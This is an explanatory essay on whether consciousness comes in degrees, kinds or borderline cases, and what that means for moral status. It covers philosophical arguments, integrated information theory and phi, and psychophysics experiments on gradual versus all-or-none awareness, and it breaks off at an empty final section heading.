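# Degrees and kinds of consciousness, and whether moral concern should depend on resemblance to human experience

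## Consciousness, moral status and four claims that are easily confused

Consciousness is subjective experience, such as the look of a page, the sting of a pinch, or a mood that lasts all afternoon. Many people picture it as an inner light that is on in humans and dogs and off in rocks, and are unsure about slugs and fetuses. Many also think that consciousness is what makes a being matter morally, so a person can damage a rock but not wrong it.

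Philosophers have questioned whether consciousness is all-or-nothing and whether there is only one kind. Some hold that creatures can be conscious to different degrees, and some that a creature can be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. Others think that there are several kinds of consciousness, or that calling a creature conscious means only that its states are enough like ours. If any of these views is right, it is harder to say which beings deserve moral concern and how much. One proposal is that the more a being's experience resembles human experience, the stronger its claim to moral concern.

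### What "conscious" means

Subjective experience is called phenomenal consciousness. A being has it when there is something it is like to be that being, a phrase from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats, and a mental state has it when there is something it is like to be in that state. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition that breaks the notion into simpler parts, and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, defines it by example instead. Silently humming a tune, remembering a recent fright and noticing how thirst feels share an obvious property that a good deal of what goes on in a mind lacks. For example, a person's knowledge that pomegranates are red lacks it when they aren't thinking about pomegranates.

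In everyday speech, "conscious" often just means awake and responsive, which is different from having experiences. Dreamers have experiences while asleep, and the philosopher Andrew Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, adds the example of a paralysed person who responds to nothing but may feel a great deal. Rosenthal and Weisberg, in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, allow that frogs and lizards might be awake and alert without having any conscious mental states.

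Access consciousness, a term from the philosopher Ned Block, means that information is available for reasoning and for controlling action, including spoken report in humans. One can distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness and still treat it as evidence of phenomenal consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* compares this to treating fever as a sign of influenza, even though the two are different things.

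Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself, and it comes in degrees. Any animal that moves about must be able to tell changes caused by its own movement from changes in the world. Recognising one's own body in a mirror takes more self-awareness, and thinking of oneself as the lasting subject of a stream of experiences takes still more. Phenomenal consciousness does not seem to require that last degree. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, find it conceivable that an animal has a rich, continuous stream of experience without being aware of itself as its subject.

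### Feeling, welfare and moral status

Some experiences feel good or bad, a quality that philosophers and psychologists call valence. Pain and fear have negative valence, while comfort and joy have positive valence. Many experiences, such as the sight of a grey wall, seem to have almost none.

Chalmers notes in *Sentience and Moral Status* that writers use "sentience" to mean phenomenal consciousness in general, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and sometimes mere sensory responsiveness, with or without experience. The second meaning is the most useful, since "consciousness" already covers the first. In this sense, a being can be conscious without being sentient. Chalmers's imaginary "philosophical Vulcan", for example, consciously perceives, thinks and pursues goals, but nothing ever feels good or bad to it.

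A being has moral status when it has interests that matter morally in their own right. A cup has none, so smashing it may wrong its owner but not the cup. Chalmers distinguishes full from partial moral status. A being has full moral status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way, and partial moral status if it matters for its own sake to some extent. A welfare subject is a being for whom things can go well or badly. Chalmers finds it plausible that beings have moral status because they are welfare subjects, although some environmental thinkers would grant a forest some moral status even if nothing in it had experiences.

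Sentientism is the view that phenomenal consciousness, or sentience, has a distinctive role in grounding value and moral status. Because "sentience" is ambiguous, so is sentientism. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer tied moral concern to the capacity to suffer or enjoy. Chalmers thinks this criterion is too narrow because it would deny moral status to the Vulcan, whose life seems to him to matter about as much as a human's.

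### What consciousness might be

Physicalists hold that conscious states are nothing over and above physical states. A pain, on this view, is some complicated happening in a body, and nobody needs to add a soul or a special mental ingredient to get the feeling. (Some writers call the view materialism.)

Dualists deny that the mind is entirely physical. Substance dualists hold that mind and matter are different kinds of thing. Property dualists hold that a brain has conscious properties in addition to its physical ones, so feeling pain is distinct from the neural activity that goes with it.

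Physicalists also disagree about which physical facts matter. A functional property is defined by what a state does in a mind. Pain, for example, results from injury and leads an animal to avoid the cause and protect the wound. A neural property is defined by the brain tissue and activity that carry out this function. An octopus and a human might share the functional property even though their nervous systems have little in common.

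Four scientific theories come up again and again:

- According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its information widely enough for many processes, such as memory, planning and speech, to use it.
- According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when its owner is aware of it by representing herself as being in it.
- According to recurrent processing theory, a sensory state is conscious when signals in the sensory cortex run backwards as well as forwards in the right way.
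- According to integrated information theory, consciousness is integrated information, roughly the information that a system carries as a unified whole and not merely in its separate parts.

The choice of theory matters for the on-off picture because any of these properties might come in degrees or lack a sharp boundary. Lee (2023) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory is correct, and that most theories imply that it does.

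### Four claims and one octopus

Lee separates three questions about consciousness: whether it comes in degrees, whether it varies along several dimensions, and whether it is always determinate that a being has it. He argues that answering one leaves the others open. The idea that "conscious" means "like us" raises a fourth question, about what the word refers to. People who doubt that consciousness is all-or-nothing often confuse these questions without noticing. The octopus is a useful case for distinguishing them, because its nervous system is spread through its body, and a ring of nerves around the top of its arms works with some independence from its brain.

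The degrees thesis is the claim that some beings, or some mental states, are more phenomenally conscious than others. On this claim, an octopus could be less conscious than a human in much the way that it has less mass. Lee's comparison with mass shows how little the thesis implies. Things differ in how much mass they have, but whether a thing has any mass is never a matter of degree. Similarly, an octopus could definitely be conscious while having only a small amount of consciousness, and that consciousness could be the same in kind as a human's. If "conscious" names that quantity wherever it occurs, then whether a being is conscious, and how much, does not depend on its likeness to humans.

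Now suppose that the octopus is a borderline case, so it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that it is conscious. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that such cases exist and compares them to a man just short of outright bald, or a turquoise that is kind of green. Being a borderline case differs from being dimly conscious, because a dimly conscious creature is definitely conscious. It also differs from having blurry experience. Lee remarks that an impressionist painting depicts a garden imprecisely, although there is a precise fact about where the brushstrokes lie. Similarly, a creature with blurry experience still definitely has experience, whereas there is no fact about whether the borderline octopus has any.

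An octopus could be a borderline case of consciousness even if consciousness had no degrees. Trees vary in height and age, but no tree is more of a tree than another, and some large shrubs are still neither clearly trees nor clearly something else. Consciousness might work the same way, with all clear cases equally conscious and the octopus a borderline case. The vagueness could also come from a single property, such as having enough information-sharing in the nervous system. The octopus's borderline status would then have nothing to do with different kinds of consciousness or with how much it resembles a human.

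The claim that consciousness comes in kinds means here that beings differ in how their consciousness is built, and that these differences do not reduce to more or less of one thing. This goes beyond the trivial claim that experiences vary in what they are like, as seeing red differs from smelling smoke. Birch and colleagues ask whether an octopus might have two conscious perspectives on the world, or even nine, where a healthy human has one, though they say that current evidence does not settle the question. They recommend giving each species a consciousness profile, which describes its position on several separate dimensions, such as how unified its experience is and how finely it perceives.

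On their view, the question whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that such questions do make sense, and having several dimensions does not by itself rule out an overall amount. Health has many dimensions, and some people are still healthier than others. But consciousness can come in different kinds even if it does not come in degrees. A red ball and a blue ball differ in colour, though neither is more coloured than the other. Likewise, an octopus with nine perspectives might have its own kind of consciousness and be a clear case of a conscious being, no less conscious than a human, whether or not anything in it resembled us.

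The last claim is about what the word "conscious" means. On the similarity account, people pick out certain states in themselves, such as seeing a red sunset or smelling rotten eggs, and form the idea of "that sort of state". They then apply the idea to other beings whose states are similar enough to their own. In a hard case such as an octopus, on this account, once we know all the similarities and differences between its states and ours, there is no further fact to discover about whether it is conscious.

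The similarity account does not by itself imply that consciousness has degrees or borderline cases, even though similarity comes in degrees. Legal adulthood is a sharp line that people drew across a smooth scale of ages. No deeper fact makes eighteen the correct place for it, yet a sixty-year-old is no more of a legal adult than a thirty-year-old. If usage had fixed an equally sharp standard of likeness for "conscious", and the octopus met it, the octopus would be conscious without qualification, to the same extent and in the same way as anything else that met it. Actual usage is surely looser than the law, which is why philosophers who hold the similarity account usually expect a large grey area among animals.

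All four claims differ from uncertainty about whether an animal is conscious. The 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which more than 500 scientists and philosophers signed within weeks, states that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in octopuses and many other invertebrates. Someone can accept this and still believe that an octopus is either conscious or not, with no degrees in between, and that nobody yet knows which.

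### Who counts, how much, and why

Moral questions about consciousness are just as easily confused. One is which beings have moral status at all. Muehlhauser (2017) examined this question in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* to inform Open Philanthropy's grant-making. He used phenomenal consciousness as his criterion for moral status because so many people endorse that criterion.

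How much a being counts is a separate question from whether it counts. Two people can agree that octopuses have moral status but disagree about whether an hour of octopus pain is as bad as an hour of human pain. They can also agree on that comparison but disagree about why octopuses count. One might say it is because octopuses can suffer, and the other because they have goals of their own. This disagreement would not show until they considered a creature that has goals but cannot suffer, such as Chalmers's Vulcan.

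The four claims about consciousness affect these questions differently. Borderline cases make it hard to say who counts, if moral status requires consciousness and there is no fact about whether an octopus is conscious. The degrees thesis bears most obviously on how much an animal counts, but it doesn't settle this, because a less conscious animal might still be in terrible pain. Differences in kind make it hard to compare one animal's suffering with another's. The similarity account bears on why animals count, since it raises the question of how so much could depend on a classification that starts from ourselves.

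On the resemblance view, a being's claim to moral concern depends on how closely its experience resembles human experience. The view mainly concerns how much a being matters. An octopus has a strong claim if its pain is a lot like human pain. Its claim is weaker if its experience is spread over nine loosely connected perspectives and is unlike anything we know, even if the animal is fully and definitely conscious. The view also has an implication for which beings matter at all, since one whose experience had nothing in common with ours would have no claim. Its defenders need a separate argument for why resemblance to one particular species should carry this weight.

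A person can hold either the resemblance view or the similarity account and reject the other, though the two are easily confused. The similarity account is about when the word "conscious" applies, so someone could accept it and still give every conscious being equal concern. A dualist who thinks that consciousness is a further fact, independent of any likeness to us, could still care most about the minds most like her own. The resemblance view also does not follow from the practice of looking for human-like behaviour in animals. If an octopus nurses an injured arm as a person would, we have some reason to think that it feels pain, and someone can accept that reason while believing that any such pain would matter just as much in a creature nothing like us.

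## Whether one being can be more conscious than another

Scientists who study consciousness often assume that one being can be more conscious than another. They describe a drowsy patient as less conscious than an alert one and an infant as less conscious than an adult, and some put animals on the same scale. Some philosophers have objected that these comparisons make no sense. Lee wrote *Degrees of Consciousness* in reply to them. He had addressed the same question in *Does sentience come in degrees?* (2020), a commentary on a paper about invertebrate minds.

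### The determinacy objection

The philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen objected to degrees of consciousness in 2016, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers did so in his 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds*. Their arguments differ in detail but share a core:

1. For any being, there is a definite yes-or-no answer to the question whether it has experience.
2. If there is always a definite yes-or-no answer to whether a thing has some property, then nothing can have more of that property than something else has.
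3. So no being can be more conscious than another.

Carruthers defends the first premise in The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020). He grants that a person can be only partly awake, like a patient as the anaesthetic takes effect, and that perception can be faint, as when someone barely makes out a shape in the evening mist. But he argues that it is definitely like something to be partly awake or to see an indistinct shape, so wakefulness or clarity varies in these cases while the experience itself is simply present.

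Philosophers who believe in borderline cases of consciousness reject the first premise. Lee doesn't need to, because he thinks the second is false. Mass is his counterexample: a thing either has some or has none, yet bricks have more of it than feathers. Determinacy and degrees can therefore combine in four ways. He calls a property "dichotomous" if it does not come in degrees. Familiar properties fit all four:

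| | Comes in degrees | Dichotomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Determinate** | Having mass: a thing has some or none, and some things have more than others | Being an even number: every whole number is even or odd, and 8 is no more even than 6 |
| **Indeterminate** | Being bald: some men are balder than others, and some are neither clearly bald nor clearly not | Being a lake: no lake is more of a lake than another, but some waters are neither clearly lakes nor clearly ponds |

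The determinacy objection works only if consciousness is like the evenness of a number, which doesn't come in degrees. If consciousness is like mass, a fish could definitely be conscious and still be less conscious than a human.

Lee also distinguishes coming in degrees from varying smoothly, a point that Lopez (2024) takes up in *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness*. Hue varies smoothly around the colour circle, but no hue is more of a hue than another. The number of prime factors of a whole number comes in degrees, but only in whole steps. For example, 12 has three (2, 2 and 3) and 7 has one, but no number has two and a half.

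This distinction weakens one of Carruthers's supporting points. He cites evidence that activity in the human brain spreads widely if it crosses a sharp threshold and otherwise fails to spread. But even if consciousness begins suddenly, there may be more or less of it after that, just as a tap can stay dry for the first quarter turn and then run at anything from a trickle to full flow. Lopez, however, suspects that smoothness and degrees do go together in the case of consciousness.

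In Lopez's summary, Bayne and his colleagues argue that consciousness requires a subjective point of view and that points of view do not come in degrees, so consciousness does not either. She also presents a rival argument that consciousness requires attention and that attention comes in degrees, so consciousness does too. The two arguments cannot both be sound, and Lopez concludes that neither settles the question as it stands.

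The mistake in both arguments is inferring what consciousness is like from what it requires. Winning an election requires votes, and a candidate can have more or fewer of them, but she either wins or loses. Wealth comes in degrees, even though it requires owning things and a person either owns a given house or doesn't. Bayne and his colleagues would have a better argument if being conscious were the same as having a point of view, with nothing else in it that could vary. Lopez mentions philosophers who deny that consciousness even requires a point of view, citing states in which the sense of self dissolves. She also thinks a first-person perspective might itself be more or less subjective.

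So the determinacy objection fails logically, but the comparison with mass does not show that consciousness comes in degrees. We know what a brick has more of than a feather, and we can compare them on a balance. Carruthers could accept all four boxes of the table and still ask what a more conscious being is supposed to have more of, besides wakefulness and clarity.

### The ordering objection

The natural answer is that there is too much to choose from. Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, lists five ways in which experience can be greater or lesser:

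- Intensity: a rock concert compared with a noise at the edge of hearing.
- Complexity: the sight of a Paris street compared with a smell of mint.
- Determinacy: a tomato seen straight ahead compared with the same tomato at the edge of vision, where its shape is less exact. (This is determinacy in what an experience presents, not in whether there is an experience.)
- Access: how much of an experience gets into working memory, where it can guide action.
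- Repertoire: how many different experiences a creature is able to have. A snail's repertoire may be much smaller than a newborn's, and a newborn's is smaller than an adult's.

These can come apart. Someone who stares at a blank wall has an experience of very low complexity, but the wall's colour may look perfectly determinate. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen make the same basic point about the variety of dimensions, and it leads to a second objection:

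1. If some beings are more conscious than others, then there is a single scale on which all conscious beings have a place.
2. Conscious beings differ along several dimensions, and nothing tells us how to combine these into a single scale.
3. So no being is more conscious than another.

Lee replies with the example of size. Things can be long, wide or tall, so it may be unclear whether a ladder is bigger than an armchair, but a wardrobe is still bigger than a shoebox. The first premise is too demanding, because "more than" can hold between some pairs of things without holding between every pair. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering.

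An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for consciousness. Suppose that only complexity and intensity matter, and that a human scores 8 for complexity and 3 for intensity, an octopus 5 and 6, and a fish 2 and 2. Under a cautious rule, one being is more conscious than another if it scores at least as high on both dimensions and higher on at least one. The human and the octopus both rank above the fish, because each scores higher on both dimensions. But the rule does not rank the human and the octopus against each other, because the human scores higher on complexity and lower on intensity.

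The rule does not rank the human and the octopus, but that does not make them equally conscious. If the octopus's intensity rose from 6 to 7, putting it at (5, 7), it would be more conscious than before. If it had been exactly level with the human, it would now be more conscious than her. But she would still have greater complexity, so the rule would still not rank them.

We get the same result if we put the scores on a single scale. Let *w* be the weight given to complexity, between 0 and 1, and let 1 − *w* be the weight given to intensity. The human's total is then 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 5*w*. The octopus's total is 6 − *w*, and the fish's is 2 whatever the weights. The human scores higher than the octopus if *w* is more than one half, and lower if it is less. Both score higher than the fish for every *w*, so we can rank the fish last without knowing how to weigh complexity against intensity.

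This answers the objection, but it doesn't allow many actual comparisons. A being ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every dimension, which is harder when there are more dimensions. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated and ties never happened, one of two randomly chosen animals would beat the other on both of two dimensions half the time. With five dimensions the chance falls to one in sixteen, and with ten to one in 512. Real dimensions are probably related, since a creature with a larger brain may do better on several at once, so the true chances are probably higher. Even so, the claim that humans are more conscious than all other animals would be false if even one species beat us on one relevant dimension.

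It is also unclear which dimensions count. One pebble can be rounder and shinier than another without being more of a pebble. A woman at a rock concert has more intense experiences than she has in a quiet library, but few people would say that she is more conscious at the concert. Lee's example of size avoids this difficulty because length, width and height are obviously dimensions of size. Nobody has an equally obvious list for consciousness, and a partial ordering built from the wrong dimensions would rank beings by something other than how conscious they are.

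### What ordinary language shows

English speakers may already know whether consciousness comes in degrees. We say that one towel is damper than another, but not that one number is more prime than another. Lee and Mankowitz argue that "conscious" is sometimes a matter of degree, like "damp", even in its phenomenal sense.

Linguists call adjectives gradable when they go naturally with degree words such as "more", "slightly" and "very". These adjectives differ in how much of the property a thing must have for the adjective to apply. The standard for "tall" shifts with context, so a person who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player. "Full", strictly speaking, requires the maximum, while "damp" requires only some minimal amount of moisture. Lee and Mankowitz place "conscious" in the same group as "damp".

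Adjectives differ in what their comparisons imply. If Ann is taller than Beth, Ann may still be short. If one towel is damper than another, the first must be damp, while the second may be damp or dry. "The human is more conscious than the fish" seems to work like the towel comparison, implying that the human is conscious but leaving open whether the fish is. If Lee and Mankowitz are right, being conscious is also like having mass, in that any amount is enough for the description to apply. This may partly explain why consciousness can seem both all-or-nothing and a matter of degree.

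Those who think one being can be more conscious than another still have to explain why intelligent speakers find the comparison absurd. One reason is the phrase philosophers use to introduce phenomenal consciousness, "something it is like." Adding "more" to it produces sentences that are barely English, such as "There is more something it is like to be a human than a fish." Lee and Mankowitz respond to objections of this sort, and the bad grammar proves little anyway. "There is more something in this cupboard than in that one" is just as ungrammatical, but one cupboard can hold more than another.

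Another source of resistance is that "more conscious" is ambiguous. Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, distinguishes subjectivity, which makes a being feel some way at all, from phenomenal character, which is what it feels like to be that being. He compares subjectivity to an inner light and phenomenal character to the room it illuminates. One being's experience can be richer than another's without its subjectivity being any greater. Two people who disagree about whether an adult is more conscious than a baby might therefore agree about the baby, because one is thinking of how rich its experience is and the other of its subjectivity.

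People can also use comparative language about a property that has no degrees. They call a woman "very pregnant" to say that she is close to giving birth, even though pregnancy is a yes-or-no condition. "More conscious" could work the same way if speakers are really describing alertness or richness of perception. Lee and Mankowitz claim only that "conscious" *sometimes* has a gradable use in the phenomenal sense, and they treat what this shows about consciousness itself as a further question.

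Linguistic tests leave a lot open even for words that are plainly gradable. Some philosophers have used such tests to argue that only what is perfectly good counts as morally "good", and that only what is optimally rational counts as "rational". Vayrynen (2026), in *High Standards*, accepts that both words are gradable but argues that the standard for each is high but below the maximum. If philosophers can disagree this much about "good", the grammar of "conscious" is unlikely to settle what brains or minds have more or less of. The grammar does count against the charge that the question is meaningless, because speakers readily understand the question, and sounding odd in academic discussion is not enough reason to dismiss it.

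### Having more of whatever consciousness is

Lee proposes that to be more conscious is to have more of whatever consciousness is. On this view, having more of something that merely accompanies consciousness, such as intelligence or blood flow, does not in itself make a being more conscious. Humans have more neurons than fish, for example, but few people think that consciousness simply is having neurons, so the extra neurons are not in themselves extra consciousness. To find out whether consciousness comes in degrees, we first need a theory of what it is, and then we have to check whether that thing comes in degrees.

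William Lycan reaches a similar position in IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, where he says the answer depends on what you think consciousness is. If the word means perceptual consciousness of the surrounding world, he thinks it comes in degrees because perception does. A defender of the determinacy objection would reply that Lycan has changed the subject, since Carruthers also accepts degrees of perceptual awareness. That reply is fair only if phenomenal consciousness is something over and above the right sort of perception, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether it is.

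Lee concludes that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious because the brain broadcasts its information. On one version, a state that reaches memory, planning and speech would be more conscious than one that reaches only memory, because it is broadcast more widely. But a theorist could instead hold that a state is conscious if at least five systems receive its information. A state that reaches ten systems would then be no more conscious than one that reaches five. The same experiments might fit both versions, and scientists have rarely needed to choose between them.

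Recurrent processing theory can be read in the same two ways. Feedback signals, which run backwards through the sensory cortex, can vary in strength, duration and how much of the cortex they involve. If consciousness is this feedback, a being can have more of it in several ways, and we may again get only a partial ordering. If consciousness is feedback above some threshold, any further increase makes no difference to how conscious a being is.

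Higher-order theories are harder to reconcile with degrees of consciousness. On the simplest version, a person's pain is conscious when she has a suitable thought that she is in pain. She either has such a thought or she doesn't, so it seems that the pain can't be more or less conscious. Versions that compare this self-awareness to perception allow for degrees more easily, because a person could perceive her own states in more or less detail. But a theorist would need a further argument to show that more detailed awareness of a pain makes it more conscious, rather than just changing what it is like.

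Property dualism does not by itself settle whether consciousness comes in degrees. A dualist could believe in a law of nature by which more broadcasting produces more consciousness, or one by which any broadcasting above a threshold produces the same amount.

Carruthers accepts a form of global workspace theory and thinks that broadcasting in adult humans is all-or-nothing. He finds the matter much less clear-cut across species, because the systems that receive the broadcast in other animals are only more or less like the human ones. In a reply to a reader of The Brains Blog, he extends this to infants and some adults with brain damage. He writes that the best theory applies to them by degrees but that phenomenal consciousness cannot come in degrees, so he concludes that there is no fact about whether they have it.

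Someone persuaded by Lee could draw the opposite conclusion from the same theory. If consciousness is broadcasting to certain systems, and infants have this to a lesser extent, then infants are less conscious than adults, and the impression that consciousness cannot come in degrees is a mistake. Carruthers rejects degrees because of how we apply the idea of consciousness to our own states. But first-person reflection is a poor guide to whether consciousness has lower degrees, since no one can remember being an infant and compare. The trolley and mist cases don't give enough support to his premise that degrees make no sense. They show that dim experience is definitely experience, which a defender of degrees already accepts.

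Lopez looks for properties that consciousness needs whichever theory is true, and her candidate is attention. She admits that attention is not consciousness itself, since experiments suggest that people can attend to things unconsciously. But she thinks it may be a constituent of consciousness and not just a cause. If a constituent of consciousness comes in degrees, that gives some reason to think consciousness does too. The approach is useful only if attention is a constituent, which philosophers such as Ned Block doubt. It also has to deal with the familiar alternative that more attention might make a person's experience clearer or more intense without making it any more of an experience.

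### Phi as a measure of consciousness

Integrated information theory is the clearest example of a theory that treats consciousness as a matter of degree. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who created it, wrote in 2008 that consciousness "is not an all-or-none property, but is graded". According to *Integrated information theory* (Tononi, 2015), one can in principle work out from a system's physical state whether it is conscious, how conscious it is, and which experience it is having. A number called phi (Φ) measures how conscious the system is.

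Phi measures integrated information, which is the information a system has as a whole beyond that in its parts. Philosophy Now's *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* contrasts a printed page, whose information is just the sum of the information in its parts, with a brain. Cutting a brain in two would destroy much of its structure, along with information that depended on the connections between the halves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the elements of a conscious system must also affect one another, which requires feedback loops. A system in which signals travel only forwards has no integrated information, however cleverly it behaves.

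A simplified form of the 2008 measure can be worked out for two switches, A and B. Each is either on or off, and at every tick of a clock each takes the state the other had one tick earlier. If A is now on and B is off, then one tick ago A was off and B was on. The pair's present state therefore identifies one past state out of four, which is two bits of information. If A is taken alone, with random noise in place of its input from B, its present state gives no information about its own past state. The same is true of B, so the parts yield zero bits. Phi is the information in the whole beyond that in its parts, which here is two bits.

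Suppose instead that each switch keeps its own state from tick to tick. We can still work out the pair's past state from its present state, so the whole still gives two bits. But A alone now gives one bit about its own past, and so does B. Subtracting the parts from the whole leaves nothing, so phi is zero. For larger systems, the calculation has to cover the many ways of dividing them into parts, and it becomes unmanageable for systems much smaller than a human brain.

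If consciousness is integrated information, Lee's test has an easy answer, because a system with more integrated information has more of what consciousness is. But Pautz points out that one can accept the theory without accepting this identity. A dualist might hold that phi and consciousness are distinct but linked by a law of nature. Phi would then indicate the degree of consciousness as the height of mercury indicates temperature, and something else, in consciousness itself, would have to increase with it.

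Phi does more than rank beings, because its scale starts from zero and allows ratios, as mass does. It also has no upper limit. If a few drinks halve the phi of someone's brain, the theory implies that she is half as conscious as she was. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used these features to argue against the theory. He calculated that very simple devices can have enormous phi. One example is a circuit that decodes a Reed–Solomon code, of the kind that lets a CD player recover music from a scratched disc. Another is a large network of logic gates that each only check whether their inputs differ. According to the theory, such a device with enough parts would be billions of times more conscious than a human.

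Aaronson took this to be absurd. Tononi replied in "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider", which Aaronson published in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepts that simple grids can be conscious. He argues that a person staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious despite seeing almost nothing, so we should not expect a highly conscious system to do anything interesting. Pautz does not think Aaronson's examples refute the theory, because successful theories in physics also have strange consequences. But he adds the condition that the theory must fit the human evidence and be more elegant than its rivals. Intuitions about grids are weak evidence, but there is little reason to give them up unless the theory fits the human evidence.

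In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo argues that Tononi never justifies the principle behind integrated information theory, that consciousness depends on ruling out alternatives. Tononi compares a person looking at a dark room with a photodiode, a simple light sensor, facing the same room. The photodiode's response rules out only one alternative, that the room is light. The person's experience rules out countless others, such as every other scene she might have seen, and Tononi takes this to explain why she is conscious and the sensor is not, or hardly at all. Cerullo replies that the person and the photodiode differ in many other ways, and the thought experiment gives no reason to pick this one.

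Pautz's main complaint is that nobody has said what phi is supposed to measure. The candidates are his five dimensions. Tononi cannot mean intensity or complexity, because he says that the experience of a blank wall can be highly conscious, and it has little of either. Determinacy and access are more promising, but phi cannot be proportional to them because they have a maximum and phi can rise without limit. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch say that a person's level of consciousness falls when she is drowsy or drunk, and her experience may well become less determinate and less available for guiding action then. But an experience cannot become more determinate about colour once it presents the most specific shade that she can perceive, and access is complete once she has taken in everything that the experience contains.

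Repertoire has no obvious maximum, and it would explain why someone can be highly conscious in front of a blank wall, because she could have had many other experiences. However, she presumably keeps her capacity for most of them when she is tired, so it's hard to see why her level of consciousness should drop as she gets drowsy. A defender might answer that the repertoire should include only experiences that her brain could produce in its present state. That would help with drowsiness, but her level of consciousness would then depend on experiences she isn't having, and two people with exactly the same experience could differ greatly in how conscious they are. Pautz compares the theory, as it stands, to the claim that phi measures the "bling-value" of consciousness, with no account of what bling-value is.

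Without an answer, the theory is difficult to test as a theory of degrees. Experiments that stimulate the brain magnetically and record its electrical activity do suggest that it integrates less information during dreamless sleep. On this basis, IEEE Spectrum's *A Bit of Theory* proposes treating the phi of a dreamless sleeper or an anaesthetised patient as a practical threshold for consciousness. Researchers cannot calculate phi for a whole brain, so one group developed a more manageable index of the complexity of the brain's response to stimulation, and found that it tracks consciousness in patients. Critics have questioned whether this index relates directly to phi. Even if it does, distinguishing sleeping people from waking ones tests only whether someone is conscious. To confirm that a person is half as conscious as before, a researcher would need some independent way to recognise half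 as much consciousness.

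## Experiments on whether awareness is gradual or all-or-none

Most theories of consciousness can be interpreted as saying that awareness is either gradual or all-or-none, and psychologists have tried to find out by experiment which is right. They ask whether a person's awareness of a single thing, such as a word on a screen, grows gradually as the word becomes easier to see or arrives all at once. This question is narrower than whether one being can be more conscious than another.

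The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues predict that awareness arrives all at once. In their version of global workspace theory, a word that is strong enough and gets enough attention sets off what they call ignition, a sudden burst of activity linking distant parts of the brain. Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, explain that ignition is supposed to happen at the moment the word goes from unseen to seen. If so, people should rarely half-see a word.

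### Words in the attentional blink

People who watch a rapid stream of items for two targets often miss the second if it follows soon after the first, an effect called the attentional blink. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, used this effect to make words hard to see and asked participants to rate how visible each word had been. The scale had 21 positions, with labels only at the two ends, but participants rarely chose the positions in between. They either identified a word in the blink as well as they identified words outside it, or did not detect it at all.

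Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, found the same pattern with digits. They flashed a digit and then covered it with a mask, a second image that interferes with seeing the first. They used six delays between digit and mask and, judging by the statistics they report, twelve participants. Visibility ratings went above 25% of the scale in 0.3% of trials with no digit and in 97.4% of trials at the longest delay. At intermediate delays, ratings clustered at zero and at the maximum, with few around 25%. Most of the change from "not seen" to "seen" happened between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds.

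Recordings of electrical activity at the scalp seem to support this. In lecture slides, Dehaene (2026) still presents results that he, Claire Sergent and Sylvain Baillet published in 2005. Seen and unseen words produced the same early responses in the visual areas at the back of the brain. The responses diverged suddenly at about 270 milliseconds, and the difference was all-or-none by the time of two late waves, at about 436 and 576 milliseconds.

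The behavioural result, that ratings fall into two clusters, holds in some experiments but is not a general feature of how people rate what they see. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* describes Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010), *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, as a failure to replicate it, because participants gave middling ratings to words in the blink. It also notes that Sergent and Dehaene got middling ratings when they hid words with masks instead of using the blink. Other researchers have found such ratings with shapes, moving dots and faint gratings.

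### A scale that participants made themselves

The 21-position scale came from the experimenters. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard let their participants make the scale instead. In the study they published in 2004 as *Introspection and subliminal perception*, they flashed triangles, circles and squares for between 16 and 192 milliseconds, and participants reported the shape, colour and position of each figure and how clearly they had seen it. Participants could choose anything from two points to a hundred. According to Overgaard and Sandberg (2021), in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale*, some started with six points but found that they couldn't tell neighbouring points apart. In the end, everyone settled on four, which became the Perceptual Awareness Scale:

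1. No experience: not even a faint feeling that something appeared.
2. Brief glimpse: something was there, but the person has no idea what.
3. Almost clear experience: a blurry view, with some idea of what it was.
4. Clear experience: the person saw the whole thing without difficulty.

People who use this scale do use the middle of it. In *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, presented as a reply to Sergent and Dehaene, Overgaard, Rote and colleagues (2006) reported that ratings were spread along the scale, and that both clarity and accuracy rose roughly in line with how long the figure stayed on the screen. But in another group's 2006 pilot with simple shapes, participants found it hard to separate "brief glimpse" from "almost clear" and used each in only about one trial in six, so the experimenters merged the two, reducing the scale from four points to three.

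The scale also changed what researchers took to be unconscious. When participants could answer only "seen" or "not seen", they often identified figures that they claimed not to have seen. With four points, those who chose "no experience" did no better than chance, and those who reported a brief glimpse usually did better. Many people evidently say "not seen" when they mean that they couldn't tell what it was. Overgaard and others then tried the scale on a woman with blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to things they say they cannot see. She denied having any visual experience in one quarter of her visual field. *Seeing without Seeing?* reports their conclusion that she had vague experience there rather than unconscious vision.

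### What a middling rating means

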